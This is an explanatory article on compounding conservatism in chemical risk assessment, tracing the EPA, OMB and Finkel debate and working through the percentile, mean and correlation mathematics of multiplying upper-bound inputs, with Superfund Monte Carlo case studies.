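# Compounding conservatism: what happens when cautious assumptions are multiplied in a risk estimate

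## Risk estimates built from cautious defaults

Compounding conservatism occurs when an assessor estimates a risk by multiplying several uncertain quantities and deliberately uses a high value for each. Each value may seem reasonable alone, but the product can be far higher than the risk anyone expects. A value is called conservative if it makes an error more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. The debate over how much compounding matters developed around cancer-causing chemicals in the United States, and especially around the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The same problem arises in analyses of reactor accidents and threats from AI systems.

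### From the smokestack to the tumor

An agency can almost never observe the risk that it wants to regulate. Typical risks of concern are 1 in 10,000 or lower over a lifetime, and even in a very large population the few extra cancers would be hard to pick out from the ones that people get anyway. So the assessor builds the estimate from parts. Two policy scholars at Harvard, Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), divided the EPA's procedure into emissions, exposure and potency, which is the cancer risk that each unit of dose adds. For an air pollutant the calculation comes to roughly this:

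lifetime cancer risk = amount emitted × concentration breathed per unit emitted × potency

The assessor multiplies the result by the number of people who breathe the pollutant over a lifetime to get an expected number of cancers. When data on a particular plant or chemical are missing, the assessor uses a default assumption, which is a standard value or model that the agency chose in advance.

Emissions are the easiest part of a risk estimate, but even they can be overestimated. The EPA often assumed that plants run at full capacity, though few do. It also assumed that manufacturers would use a new dye for 40 years, when the average economic life of such dyes was less than a third of that.

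To estimate exposure, assessors use a computer model of how the substance spreads, and they have to supply the weather, the terrain and the people exposed. When the EPA modeled benzene from plants that made maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, it used weather data from Pittsburgh, where, by the agency's own account, conditions that raise ground-level concentrations are common. Industry critics redid the estimate with local weather for each plant and concluded that the EPA's figures were more than 50 percent too high on average. The EPA also calculated its "maximum individual risk" for someone who spends an entire life outdoors at the point of highest concentration, never leaving even for work or school.

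Potency is the hard part. Good human data are rare, so most estimates start with rats and mice. One group gets the highest dose that the animals can take without sickening or dying from the dose itself, another gets half of that, and sometimes another gets a quarter. All of these doses are usually far above what people meet. To get from there to a human risk, the assessor makes a run of choices, and Nichols and Zeckhauser list the ones that the EPA made:

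- It used the most sensitive strain and sex of animal.
- It counted benign tumors along with malignant ones.
- It converted animal doses to human doses by body surface instead of body weight, which raises the estimate about 13-fold for mouse data and about six-fold for rat data.
- It drew a straight line from the high doses down to zero, on the theory that even a single molecule can start a cancer. Curved alternatives fitted to the same animals often gave risks hundreds or thousands of times lower.
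- It took the steepest slope that the data could not rule out at the 95 percent confidence level, in place of the best-fitting one. That usually added a factor of two or three, and occasionally several orders of magnitude.

### Why agencies went high

The agencies chose cautious defaults because they wanted to err on the side of safety where scientific evidence was lacking. The EPA's 1986 guidelines accordingly aimed at a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. An upper bound is also a simple screening tool, since an agency can drop a hazard that looks trivial even on pessimistic assumptions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, attacked the wider practice but accepted its use for screening in its *Regulatory Program of the United States Government* (1990).

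There is also a statistical reason, which Finkel explains in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). Animal experiments are small, so they can underestimate a risk by chance. If two rodents out of fifty develop tumors, the best estimate of the risk at that dose is 4 percent. But if the true risk were 10 percent, a laboratory would still see two tumors or fewer about one time in nine. The best-fitting slope is also very sensitive to small changes in the data. Finkel compared two hypothetical experiments that differed by a single tumor and found that the best-fitting estimates of low-dose risk differed by a factor of 174, while the upper limits differed by 25 percent.

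Nichols and Zeckhauser had already answered that the upper limit masks the uncertainty without reducing it. Both sides seem right, since the upper limit gives a regulator a number that a chance result in one rat cannot overturn, but also hides how little the experiment established.

Distrust of polluters also played a part. In June 1990 the EPA took over every risk assessment in Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up the most polluted dumps. The official in charge told senators that the companies responsible for the pollution "tend to use less conservative assumptions" than the government does, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

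### Percentiles, medians and means

A stacked estimate is the figure you get by taking an upper bound at each step and multiplying the bounds together. Most of the later argument depends on where this figure falls among the values the risk might really have, and working that out takes a little statistics.

Suppose a toxicologist's best guess at some quantity is 10, and she thinks she could be off by a factor of 25 either way. Analysts usually describe this kind of doubt with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities whose logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. On a lognormal, being 25 times too high is exactly as likely as being 25 times too low. Finkel works out the summary figures for this case:

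| Summary figure | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.75 | the single most likely value |
| Median | 10 | the truth is equally likely to lie above or below it |
| Mean, or expected value | 36.5 | the average of all possible values, weighted by probability |
| 95th percentile | 141 | the truth has a 95 percent chance of lying below it |

The mean is more than three times the median because a few very large possible values raise it, and the small ones cannot fall below zero to offset them. Here the mean is at about the 79th percentile, so the true value has about a one in five chance of exceeding it. If a regulator uses 141, one critic can say that this is 188 times the most likely value, another that it is 14 times the median, and a defender that it is less than four times the mean. Much of the literature consists of comparisons like these, made with different denominators.

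The toxicologist faces uncertainty because she does not know the one true value. Variability is real difference between people, places or times, and its distribution can have the same lopsided shape. Finkel's example is indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps up from the ground. A sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes averaged about 10 picocuries per liter, but only about one in five exceeded that average. Better research reduces uncertainty but not variability, because the houses really do differ. A stacked cancer estimate mixes the two, since it includes an assumption about variability, that a person never leaves the fence line, and an assumption about something uncertain, that risk falls in a straight line down to zero dose.

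### The charge

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that policymakers knew cancer estimates were upper bounds but had little idea how much the bounds compounded. In their hypothetical example, a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the assessor uses twice the expected value for each. The estimate is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the expected risk. This result holds for lognormal curves or any other shape, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. It does depend on each input being double its expected value, and only data can show whether actual defaults are.

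Their other example is a real chemical, perchloroethylene, the main dry-cleaning solvent. Decision analysts had taken three of the choices in its potency estimate and allowed two options for each, giving eight combinations: rat or mouse data, conversion by weight or by surface area, and a curved or straight line for extrapolating to low doses. The highest estimate (mouse, surface area, straight line) was 35,000 times the lowest (rat, weight, curve). Nichols and Zeckhauser said that the science of the day could not show which combination was best. They objected that standard procedure would take the most conservative option each time and so produce the highest estimate.

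As a remedy, they wanted agencies to report how likely each estimate was and to base most decisions on the expected value. If scientists give a 90 percent chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the figure a conservative agency would use, but nearly double the most likely figure, because the expected value still takes the higher risk into account.

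### Who took it up, and who objected

In 1990, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made this criticism official. It complained that worst-case assumptions could overstate likely risks by several orders of magnitude, that assessors were hiding a margin of safety that responsible officials should choose openly, and that the result distorted the government's priorities. OMB repeated the example of five doublings and added one with ten steps, each at twice the expected value, which would make the final estimate more than 1,000 times the "most likely" risk. Because real assessments have more steps and larger biases, it argued, the overestimate would often reach a factor of a million.

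This contains a slip, because doubling each of ten expected values gives a figure 1,024 times the expected risk, not the most likely risk. In the toxicologist's example above, the two differ nearly fifty-fold. OMB extrapolated the figure of a million from the hypothetical and did not survey assessments to get it.

A workshop that Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis held in March 1991 to review the OMB document reached roughly that verdict. Evans, Graham and colleagues (1992) report in *Summary of Workshop to Review an OMB Report on Regulatory Risk Assessment* that participants agreed that agencies were hiding their uncertainty and that the hidden margins of safety differed from one chemical to the next. Participants also pointed out that OMB had picked its examples ad hoc instead of drawing a random sample of assessments, and had left out the factors that make estimates too low. They wanted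 agencies to report distributions instead of single numbers and to keep uncertainty separate from variability.

That autumn, Belzer, an OMB staff economist, made the case again in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), describing a "cascade of biases" and illustrating it with drinking water. Assessors assumed that an adult drinks two liters of tap water a day, all of it from the contaminated source, for seventy years. The average adult drank less than 0.7 liters of water a day, spent over half of waking hours away from home, and stayed nine years at one address. The assumptions were too high by factors of roughly three, two and eight, and according to Belzer, together they overstated average exposure more than fifty-fold.

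The example is a good one, but it leaves out that when a family moves out after nine years, another usually moves in and drinks from the same tap. The seventy-year assumption exaggerates the risk to a typical resident, but it may be about right for counting the cancers the well will cause. Finkel had already credited this point to one of the critics of conservatism.

Belzer also changed the meaning of the solvent figure when he restated it. Nichols and Zeckhauser had a 35,000-fold range from the lowest estimate to the highest, but Belzer wrote that the upper bound exceeds the *expected value* by a factor of about 35,000. That is a much stronger claim, and the eight combinations can't easily support it. If each were equally likely, the highest estimate could be at most eight times the average, because it would contribute an eighth of its value to that average. For the ratio to reach 35,000,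 the mouse, surface-area, straight-line combination would need a probability below 1 in 35,000, and nobody had claimed to know that it was that unlikely.

In 1993 an industry coalition, the Hazardous Waste Cleanup Project, made the same charge against Superfund in a report called *Exaggerating Risk*. The dispute had reached Congress by 1995. *Superfund Reauthorization* (1995), the House Committee on Commerce's record of a March hearing, lists a witness on behalf of the project.

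Finkel had written the main reply in 1989, before most of this. He called the critics "revisionists" but agreed with them that some worst-case assumptions were "gratuitous" shortcuts that a bit more research would have replaced. He also agreed that the same default could be extremely cautious at one site and nearly accurate at the next. But he denied that the procedure as a whole produced estimates that were systematically too high. He argued that some supposedly cautious steps are not cautious, that assessors leave out whole sources of risk, and that the critics had got the mathematics of compounding wrong.

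### What the evidence has to settle

"Too conservative" can mean several things, and an estimate can be too conservative in one sense but not another, though people on both sides tended to treat it as a single claim. One sense concerns how high the product falls in the distribution of the risk, and how far above the mean, when every input really is an upper bound. That depends on how many factors there are, how uncertain each one is, and whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

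The inputs may not all be upper bounds. Finkel points out that the EPA usually had just four groups from which to pick the "most sensitive test animal", male and female rats and male and female mice, and people could be more sensitive than any of these. If some defaults sit near or below the middle of their range, multiplying them gives a less conservative estimate than the critics supposed.

Measurement cannot fully settle which figure a decision should use. Finkel reads the choice of a 95th percentile as a judgment that underestimating a risk is nineteen times as bad as overestimating it. The median treats the two errors as equally bad, and the mean takes into account how large an error is. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the mean was the right basis for most health decisions and that any extra caution belonged in the policy, where the public could see it. A National Academies committee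 preparing the 1994 report *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* debated at length whether the EPA should lean toward plausible but cautious models or toward the estimate most likely to be true, but its members could not agree.

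## The mathematics of multiplying upper bounds

If every input to a risk estimate is an upper bound, as the critics claim, and the inputs are independent and lognormal, a short calculation gives the percentile at which the product of those bounds falls.

### The percentile formula

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so multiplying lognormal inputs means adding quantities that follow bell curves. Each input has a median m and a spread s, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. An input with s = 0.7 typically differs from its median by a factor of about 2 either way, and an input with s = 2.3 by a factor of about 10. Each percentile of a bell curve has a score z, the number of standard deviations it lies above the median, which is 0 at the median, 1.28 at the 90th percentile and 1.645 at the 95th.

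An input with median m and spread s has the value m × e^(zs) at score z. Multiplying k such values gives the product of the medians times e^(z(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)), so the spreads add in the stacked estimate.

The logarithm of the risk is a sum of independent, normally distributed terms. Their variances add, so the spread of the risk is √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²). This is less than the sum of the inputs' spreads, because an input that turns out higher than expected is often offset by one that turns out lower. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) gives an engineer's version of the rule, in which each of ten independent contributions of similar size has to be about three times more certain than the total needs to be.

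Dividing one spread by the other gives the score of the stacked estimate:

z′ = z × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

When all the spreads are equal this is just z√k. For inputs at their 95th percentiles it works out as follows.

| Number of inputs | Score z′ | Percentile of the stacked estimate | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99.0 | 1 in 100 |
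| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8 | 1 in 456 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 99.99 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 5.20 | 99.99999 | 1 in 10 million |

So the critics' basic claim is correct under these assumptions. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, took this analytic approach because people kept citing particular numerical examples, which are a poor guide to the general case. He found that the size of the effect depends on how many inputs there are, how uncertain they are relative to one another, and which percentile the assessor picks.

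How much the conservatism compounds depends on the percentile chosen. Multiplying medians adds none, because a median has a z-score of zero. Multiplying three 90th percentiles gives the 98.7th percentile of the product, and multiplying three 99th percentiles gives the 99.997th.

Compounding is strongest when the inputs are equally uncertain. If one input is much more uncertain than the rest, the others add little. For example, if one input has a 95th percentile 100 times its median and two others have 95th percentiles only twice their medians, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives an estimate at the 98.2nd percentile. With three equally uncertain inputs, the estimate would be at the 99.8th.

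*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* includes a worked example with two unequal inputs, for the non-cancer effects of the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene. The starting concentration is uncertain, with a 95th percentile 1.89 times its median. The allowance for the most sensitive 1 percent of people is also uncertain, with a 95th percentile 4.3 times its median. Multiplying these two ratios would give 8.1, but combining the distributions properly gives a 95th percentile about 4.9 times the median. The resulting limit is 0.08 parts per million, whereas multiplying the ratios would have lowered it to about 0.05.

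The formula also applies when some inputs are not upper bounds. With three equally uncertain inputs, two at the 95th percentile and one at the median, the stacked estimate is at the 97th percentile. If the third input is accidentally set at its own 5th percentile, that underestimate undoes most of the caution in the other two, and the stacked estimate drops to the 83rd percentile.

A regulator who wants the final figure to be at the 95th percentile can solve the formula for the percentile to use for each input. That is the 83rd percentile with three equally uncertain inputs and the 77th with five.

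### A worked example

Suppose a risk is the product of a concentration, an intake and a potency. Each is lognormal with a 95th percentile ten times its median, which makes s about 1.4. Setting the medians to 1 for convenience, the results are:

- stacked estimate: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000
- true 95th percentile of the risk: 10^√3, or about 54
- mean of the risk: about 19
- median of the risk: 1

The assessor meant to report the 95th percentile, but the reported number is 18 times that percentile and about 53 times the mean.

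Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposed two ways to measure this. One is the percentile that the stacked estimate reaches, here 99.8. The other is F, the ratio of the stacked estimate to the actual value at the intended percentile, here 1,000 ÷ 54. She presented analytical results for products of lognormals and then applied both measures to five published simulations.

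When the inputs are equally uncertain, the percentile of the stacked estimate depends only on how many inputs there are, but F also depends on how uncertain they are. With three inputs whose 95th percentiles are each 1.5 times the median, the stacked estimate falls at the 99.8th percentile and is 1.7 times the true 95th percentile. If each input's 95th percentile is instead 44 times its median, the stacked estimate is still at the 99.8th percentile but is about 120 times the true 95th. A critic who quotes only the percentile may therefore be describing an error of less than a factor of two.

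### Safety factors

Toxicologists who set limits for chemicals that don't cause cancer usually divide a dose from an animal study by a safety factor, often 10, for each gap in the evidence. *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses* (Gaylor and Kodell, 2000) lists the usual gaps: from animals to people, from typical to sensitive people, from short studies to long exposure, and from the lowest harmful dose to a harmless one.

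The algebra is the same if each factor of 10 covers only uncertainty. *Interpretation of Margins of Exposure for Genotoxic Carcinogens* (2013), a report for Britain's Food Standards Agency, calculates the combined factor that would give the same level of protection as each 10 gives alone. It is 26 for two factors, 54 for three, 100 for four and 170 for five. Multiplying the 10s together instead gives 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

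But part of a safety factor may cover a difference that toxicologists expect. If the safe dose for people is typically nine times lower than the animal dose, dividing by 10 leaves a margin of only 1.1. With three such factors, the combined figure has to be 870, close to the 1,000 that multiplying them gives. Critics who treat every factor of 10 as nothing but extra caution will therefore overstate the compounding, and they can't know by how much without finding out what the factors are for.

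According to the FSA report, Kodell and Gaylor concluded in 1999 that each tenfold factor probably protects less than intended, but that the product of all the factors is conservative, possibly extremely so. Both can be true, because multiplying four equally uncertain inputs, each set at only its 80th percentile, gives the 95th percentile of the product.

### When the curves are not lognormal

Whether conservatism compounds depends on the shape of the input distributions. Suppose a plant emits a small amount in 19 years out of 20 and a thousand times as much in the other year. The 95th percentile of its annual emissions is the small amount. If two independent inputs both follow this pattern, their product exceeds the product of their 95th percentiles whenever either input is high, which happens almost 10 percent of the time. Multiplying the two 95th percentiles therefore gives only about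 the 90th percentile of the product.

The FSA report gives a general limit on the chance that the stacked estimate is too low. The product can exceed the estimate only if at least one input exceeds its own bound, so the chance of an underestimate is at most the sum of the inputs' separate chances of exceeding their bounds. That is 10 percent for two 95th percentiles and 15 percent for three. Knowing that the inputs are independent barely lowers this limit, and to lower it much further an analyst also needs the shapes of their distributions.

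Analysts seldom know the shapes of those curves in the tails, which determine a figure like "1 in 8,500." The FSA report points out that the usual data sets are big enough to check a lognormal curve near its middle but not in its tail. Multiplying five upper bounds from ordinary skewed curves gives a very cautious estimate, but the last digits of 99.99 are unreliable.

### The shortcut and its error

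Some critics reasoned, without doing the algebra, that if each of five inputs has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the final estimate has a 0.05⁵ chance of being too low. That is about 1 in 3 million, which would put the estimate at the 99.99996th percentile. Finkel found this argument in a 1987 draft by Environ Corp. and called it close to "sleight-of-hand".

His objection is right, because 0.05⁵ is the chance that all five inputs exceed their bounds together, and the product can exceed the stacked estimate even when some inputs are below their bounds. In the worked example, each of the three bounds is 10, so the stacked estimate is 1,000. If the true values are 60, 6 and 3, the product is 1,080, even though two of the inputs are below their bounds. The shortcut leaves out cases like this, so with independent inputs it always gives the lowest possible chance of underestimation.

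Finkel's own comparison is misleading, though. He set the shortcut's answer for *five* inputs, 99.99996, beside the correct answer for *three*, 99.8, and contrasted a chance of 1 in 3 million with one of 1 in 500. That makes the shortcut look wrong by a factor of 6,000. The like-for-like figures are:

| Inputs at the 95th percentile | Shortcut | Correct for equal lognormals | Error in the shortcut |
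|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 99.99 (1 in 8,000) | 99.8 (1 in 456) | about 18-fold |
| Five | 99.99997 (1 in 3.2 million) | 99.99 (1 in 8,500) | about 380-fold |

The shortcut is still badly wrong, but the five-step estimate looks extremely cautious even after the correction. A regulator who sees a 1 in 8,500 chance of underestimation will probably draw the same conclusion as one who sees 1 in 3 million. Finkel conceded that even his figure of 1 in 500 made an underestimate unlikely. His better argument concerned the mean.

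### Caution measured against the mean

Unlike a percentile, the mean reflects how far off an estimate might be. For a lognormal input the mean is the median times e^(s²/2), so with k independent, equally uncertain inputs:

stacked estimate ÷ mean = e^(k(zs − s²/2))

The exponent of the upper bound grows in proportion to s, while the exponent of the mean grows with s squared. The bound is therefore well above the mean when uncertainty is moderate, but the mean exceeds it when uncertainty is very large.

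The National Academies committee that could not agree on conservative defaults published the two positions as appendices to its 1994 report. The appendix in favor, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argues in a note that if the 95th percentile of each input is close to that input's mean or below it, each additional step makes the result *less* conservative relative to the mean. Critics of cascades usually complain that each step makes the result more conservative.

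According to the formula, the ratio falls with each added step only if zs is smaller than s²/2, that is, if s is greater than 2z. For 95th percentiles, s must exceed 3.29. One standard deviation is then a factor of about 27, and the 95th percentile of the input is more than 220 times its median. The next table gives the ratio of the stacked estimate to the mean for inputs on both sides of that threshold.

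| 95th percentile of each input ÷ its median | One input | Three inputs | Five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 14 | 80 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 53 | 745 |
| 44 | 3.1 | 30 | 294 |
| 199 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The note's claim holds for inputs whose upper bound falls below their mean, as in the last row, but not for inputs whose upper bound is slightly above it. The fourth row uses the appendix's example, an input with a standard error of a factor of 25, whose mean and 95th percentile the appendix describes as virtually identical. Even there, the stacked estimate rises further above the mean with each step.

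Few single inputs seem to be uncertain enough to meet the condition. In *Uncertainty Distributions Assigned for POD and Uncertainty Factors* (2018), the safety factor for getting from a harmful dose to a harmless one has a 95th percentile only three times its median. Estimates of a plant's emissions from standard tables are much more uncertain. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which contains the appendix, puts their uncertainty at a factor of about 100 and suggests a curve on which one standard deviation is a factor of 10. That corresponds to the third row, where stacking still compounds strongly relative to the mean.

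The same formula also limits how large an overestimate critics can claim. The 95th percentile of a lognormal can never be more than 3.87 times its mean, and it reaches that maximum when it is about 15 times the median. OMB suggested that overestimates of the expected risk would often reach a factor of a million. With independent lognormal inputs at their 95th percentiles, that takes at least eleven inputs, all with spreads close to the one that maximizes this ratio. With 99th percentiles, six inputs would be enough. A factor of a million is therefore possible, but OMB did not have the evidence to say it would occur often.

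### Finkel's "factor of 100"

Finkel made his argument about the mean with three inputs, each uncertain by a "factor of 100". In his usage, a factor of X covers about two standard deviations on each side of the median, while in the 1994 appendix it covers one. His factor of 100 is therefore the same uncertainty as the appendix's factor of 10, with s about 2.3.

If the three medians multiply to 1, the figures are:

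- three 95th percentiles multiplied together: about 86,000
- three 90th percentiles multiplied together: about 7,000
- mean of the risk: about 2,800
- true 95th percentile of the risk: about 700

The stacked estimate is about 30 times the mean, and Finkel agreed that it was much too large by that standard. But the true 95th percentile is only a quarter of the mean, even though it has just a 5 percent chance of being too low. An agency that used the 95th percentile everywhere would underestimate the total harm, because a few risks in the far tail would cause most of it. Finkel suggested multiplying 90th percentiles, which he described as barely conservative relative to the mean. The resulting estimate is about two and a half times the mean.

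This part of the defense is sound, and it applies more widely than the note in the appendix. No single input has to be extraordinarily uncertain, because the spread of the product grows with each input. Once that spread passes 3.29, the true 95th percentile of the risk falls below the mean. In the worked example, where each input's 95th percentile was ten times its median, this takes six inputs instead of three. Both sides can cite this calculation, since the stacked estimate is then even further above the mean than before, while the true 95th percentile is below it.

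### Errors that go together

All of this assumes that the errors in different inputs are unrelated. If they tend to be wrong in the same direction, they stop canceling, and the distribution of the risk becomes wider. The stacked estimate doesn't change, because the assessor multiplies the same bounds as before, but it now falls at a lower percentile. With k equally uncertain inputs and a correlation r between the logarithms of every pair:

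z′ = z × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Here is the worked example again, with a stacked estimate of 1,000 throughout.

| Correlation between inputs | Percentile of the stacked estimate | True 95th percentile | Mean | Stacked estimate ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 99.997 | 17 | 4.3 | 230 |
| 0 | 99.8 | 54 | 19 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 97.8 | 281 | 357 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 95 | 1,000 | 6,800 | 0.15 |

Perfect positive correlation removes compounding, since all three inputs then reach their 95th percentiles together. As correlation increases, the mean of the product rises even more than its 95th percentile. At a correlation of 0.5 the stacked estimate is less than three times the mean, and at 1 it is far below the mean. Nichols and Zeckhauser's 32-fold figure, from five doublings, also relied on independence. With positively correlated inputs, the expected value of the product is higher than the product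 of the expected values, so the exaggeration is smaller.

Finkel gives a plausible example of correlated errors. An assessor who overlooks an indirect route of exposure may underestimate both the concentration that people encounter and the number of people who encounter it.

Correlation can also be negative. The FSA report gives the example of toxicologists chaining together ratios of doses. If a laboratory measures an intermediate dose too high, one ratio comes out too small and the next too large, because the same measurement is the denominator of one and the numerator of the other. According to the report, this effect is likely to be small. Where it occurs, multiplying cautious factors is even more conservative than it would be if the factors were independent.

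According to the FSA report, Cooke argued in 2010 that regulators who multiply fixed safety factors implicitly treat the steps as completely dependent, though most people would introduce separate steps precisely because they thought them nearly independent. The report accepts the mathematics but answers that regulators choose round numbers and want a limit that is safe enough, rather than one at an exact percentile. That fairly describes what regulators do, but it doesn't show how much margin the final number contains.

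When nobody knows how the errors are related, an analyst can calculate Fréchet bounds, which hold whatever the relationship is. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), which describes software for carrying uncertainty through a calculation, treats them as the most general option. The bounds are wide. For two inputs at the 95th percentile, they put the stacked estimate anywhere from the 90th percentile to the 100th. The EPA asks analysts who run probabilistic assessments to discuss and account for any moderate or strong correlations. The table above shows a possible reason, since a correlation of 0.5 changes the comparison with the mean by a factor of almost 20.

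### Adding upper bounds

Assessors multiply the factors along a chain of causes to estimate the risk from one chemical, then add the risks across chemicals. For a dump that contains a dozen carcinogens, the total is the sum of a dozen upper-bound risks. Cogliano (1997), in *Plausible Upper Bounds*, separated two complaints about such totals. A sum is improbable if the true total has almost no chance of being that high, and misleading if the true total is probably very different. In four case studies he found that as the number of risks grew, the sums became "increasingly improbable, but not misleading".

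Suppose each of ten chemicals has a lognormal risk with a 95th percentile ten times its median. If that percentile is used as the upper bound, each bound is about 3.8 times the chemical's mean risk, so the sum of the ten bounds is also about 3.8 times the mean of the total. The ratio is the same for a hundred chemicals. If the risks are independent, the sum of the bounds falls at a higher percentile of the total risk as chemicals are added, because high and low values average out and the true total settles near its mean. Multiplying ten such bounds, however, would exaggerate the mean by a factor of more than 500,000.

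Cogliano concluded that an assessor can adjust a sum of upper bounds downward to get a more plausible upper bound or even a central estimate. This works because the exaggeration in a sum is roughly a known constant. Anyone who objects to compounding therefore has to specify whether they mean adding or multiplying. An assessment of a site with many chemicals and a short causal chain may have far less compounding than its number of conservative figures suggests.

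### Choices between theories

Some of the largest steps in a cancer risk estimate are judgments rather than measurements. An assessor has to decide whether to draw a straight line or a curve down to low doses, and whether a tumor in a mouse indicates a risk to people. The National Research Council calls doubt about such choices model uncertainty, and distinguishes it from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of a number within an accepted theory. Model uncertainty can change an estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more even when everyone uses the same data.

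These choices have no agreed percentile. The straight line is the higher of two options, but calling it a 95th percentile would imply that someone had established a 5 percent chance that the true risk is higher still. If scientists think the straight line is more likely than not to be correct, then choosing it is a best guess and adds no caution to the final estimate.

An analyst can ask experts for the probability that each theory is right. If each step has two options and the assessor always takes the higher one, the risk can match the stacked estimate only if the higher option is correct every time. Multiplying the probabilities, which gives the wrong answer for lognormal inputs, therefore works here when the choices are independent. For three such choices at even odds, the chance is 1 in 8. If each higher option has a 10 percent chance of being right, it is 1 in 1,000. The same stacked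 estimate can be reasonable or far-fetched depending on these probabilities, which rest on judgment.

The choice of which theories to include matters as much as the weights assigned to them. Some analyses of saccharin gave potency estimates that differed by a factor of 10 billion. The National Research Council replied that a range that wide arises only when analysts include models with no biological plausibility and extrapolate them from very high doses to very low ones.

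Even when the weights are agreed, an average across theories can be a strange basis for a decision. The National Research Council describes two hypothetical situations involving the same chemical. In the first, a small experiment finds tumors in 3 of 30 mice, so the risk to mice at that dose is about 0.1 but could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.2. In the second, a large experiment finds tumors in 200 of 1,000 mice, but scientists are evenly split on whether the result applies to people, so the human risk is either 0.2 or zero. In both situations an analyst could correctly report 1,000 expected deaths a year, with limits of zero and 2,000. That is a sensible central figure in the first situation, where the doubt comes from the small number of mice. In the second, the expected number of deaths is either zero or 2,000, depending on which theory is right, so 1,000 is wrong under both.

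To illustrate the danger of averaging, the committee imagined two models of a hurricane's path, one ending in New Orleans and the other in Tampa. Relief workers stationed halfway between, in Alabama, would be useless in either case. The analogy somewhat understates the case for averaging, since a moderately strict limit on a chemical does some good if the chemical is dangerous and wastes less money than a strict one would if it isn't. The committee acknowledged that a regulator might rationally treat an even chance of zero or 2,000 deaths like a certainty of 1,000. It advised calculating a separate distribution under each theory and reporting the experts' weights beside them, without blending everything into one curve.

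## Recalculating real assessments with probability distributions

The percentile formula gives its most striking results when every input is an upper bound and all are equally uncertain, which is rarely true of official assessments. From the early 1990s, analysts therefore replaced the fixed inputs that agencies used with distributions and checked where the official figure fell among the results. Most used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input at random from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. Stanislaw Ulam had used the method at Los Alamos in 1946, but risk assessors took it up only when desktop computers became fast enough.

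If the distributions describe differences between people, each draw can represent one imaginary person. One might drink 2 liters of water a day and weigh 65 kilograms, and the next might drink 1 liter and weigh 72 kilograms. Sorting the results gives the share of the population that faces a risk above any given level.

### The target at Superfund sites

Superfund assessors estimate the risk to someone with "reasonable maximum exposure", which EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001) defines as the highest exposure that one can reasonably expect at a site. The agency wanted a case well above the average but still possible. Its standard inputs therefore mix averages, such as body weight, with high values, such as daily water intake and years spent at one address. For contaminated drinking water the calculation is:

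intake = concentration × liters per day × days per year × years ÷ (body weight × averaging time)

cancer risk = intake × potency

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, read EPA policy as setting two goals. The cancer risk left after a clean-up should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people exposed should face a risk above the chosen level. The second goal puts the target at the 90th to 95th percentile. They complained that the EPA had then issued instructions and standard inputs that overshoot this target. Both men worked for consulting firms, Harris for Environ, whose 1987 draft contained the 0.05⁵ shortcut.

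*Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998) describes Burmaster and Harris's best-known example, an assessment of chloroform in soil by New Jersey's environmental agency. The state used upper-bound values for three exposure factors and calculated a cancer risk of 8.3 in a million. Burmaster and Harris ran a simulation and found a 95th percentile of 0.95 in a million, almost nine times lower. The state's figure is within Superfund's target range for clean-up, while the simulated one is just below it.

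Three equally uncertain lognormal inputs would produce a gap of that size if each had a 95th percentile about 5.5 times its median. That is an ordinary amount of variation, so the result is believable. The official figure would then be at about the 99.8th percentile.

Whether that counts as an error depends on the target. The EPA's 2001 guidance accepts anything from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile as a plausible high-end risk, so an estimate at the 99.8th percentile is within the agency's range, although it fails the earlier test that Burmaster and Harris applied. With inputs as variable as these, the risk at the top of the EPA's range is 26 times the risk at the bottom. The agency warned that results near the 99.9th percentile can be unstable and that managers should use them with caution.

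Finley and Paustenbach (1994), in *The Benefits of Probabilistic Exposure Assessment*, examined three cases: volatile chemicals in household tap water, dioxin that drifts from a source into the food chain, and clean-up levels for dioxin in soil. They concluded that the point estimates most agencies required would nearly always exceed the risk to the 95th-percentile person by a factor of up to 5. In assessments with ten or more exposure variables, the estimate often matched the risk to the 99.9th-percentile person.

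Finley and Paustenbach's figure corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true value is higher. For ten equally uncertain inputs at their 95th percentiles, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10 million. Real assessments with many inputs compounded conservatism far less than this textbook case, as would be expected if some inputs were averages and others hardly varied.

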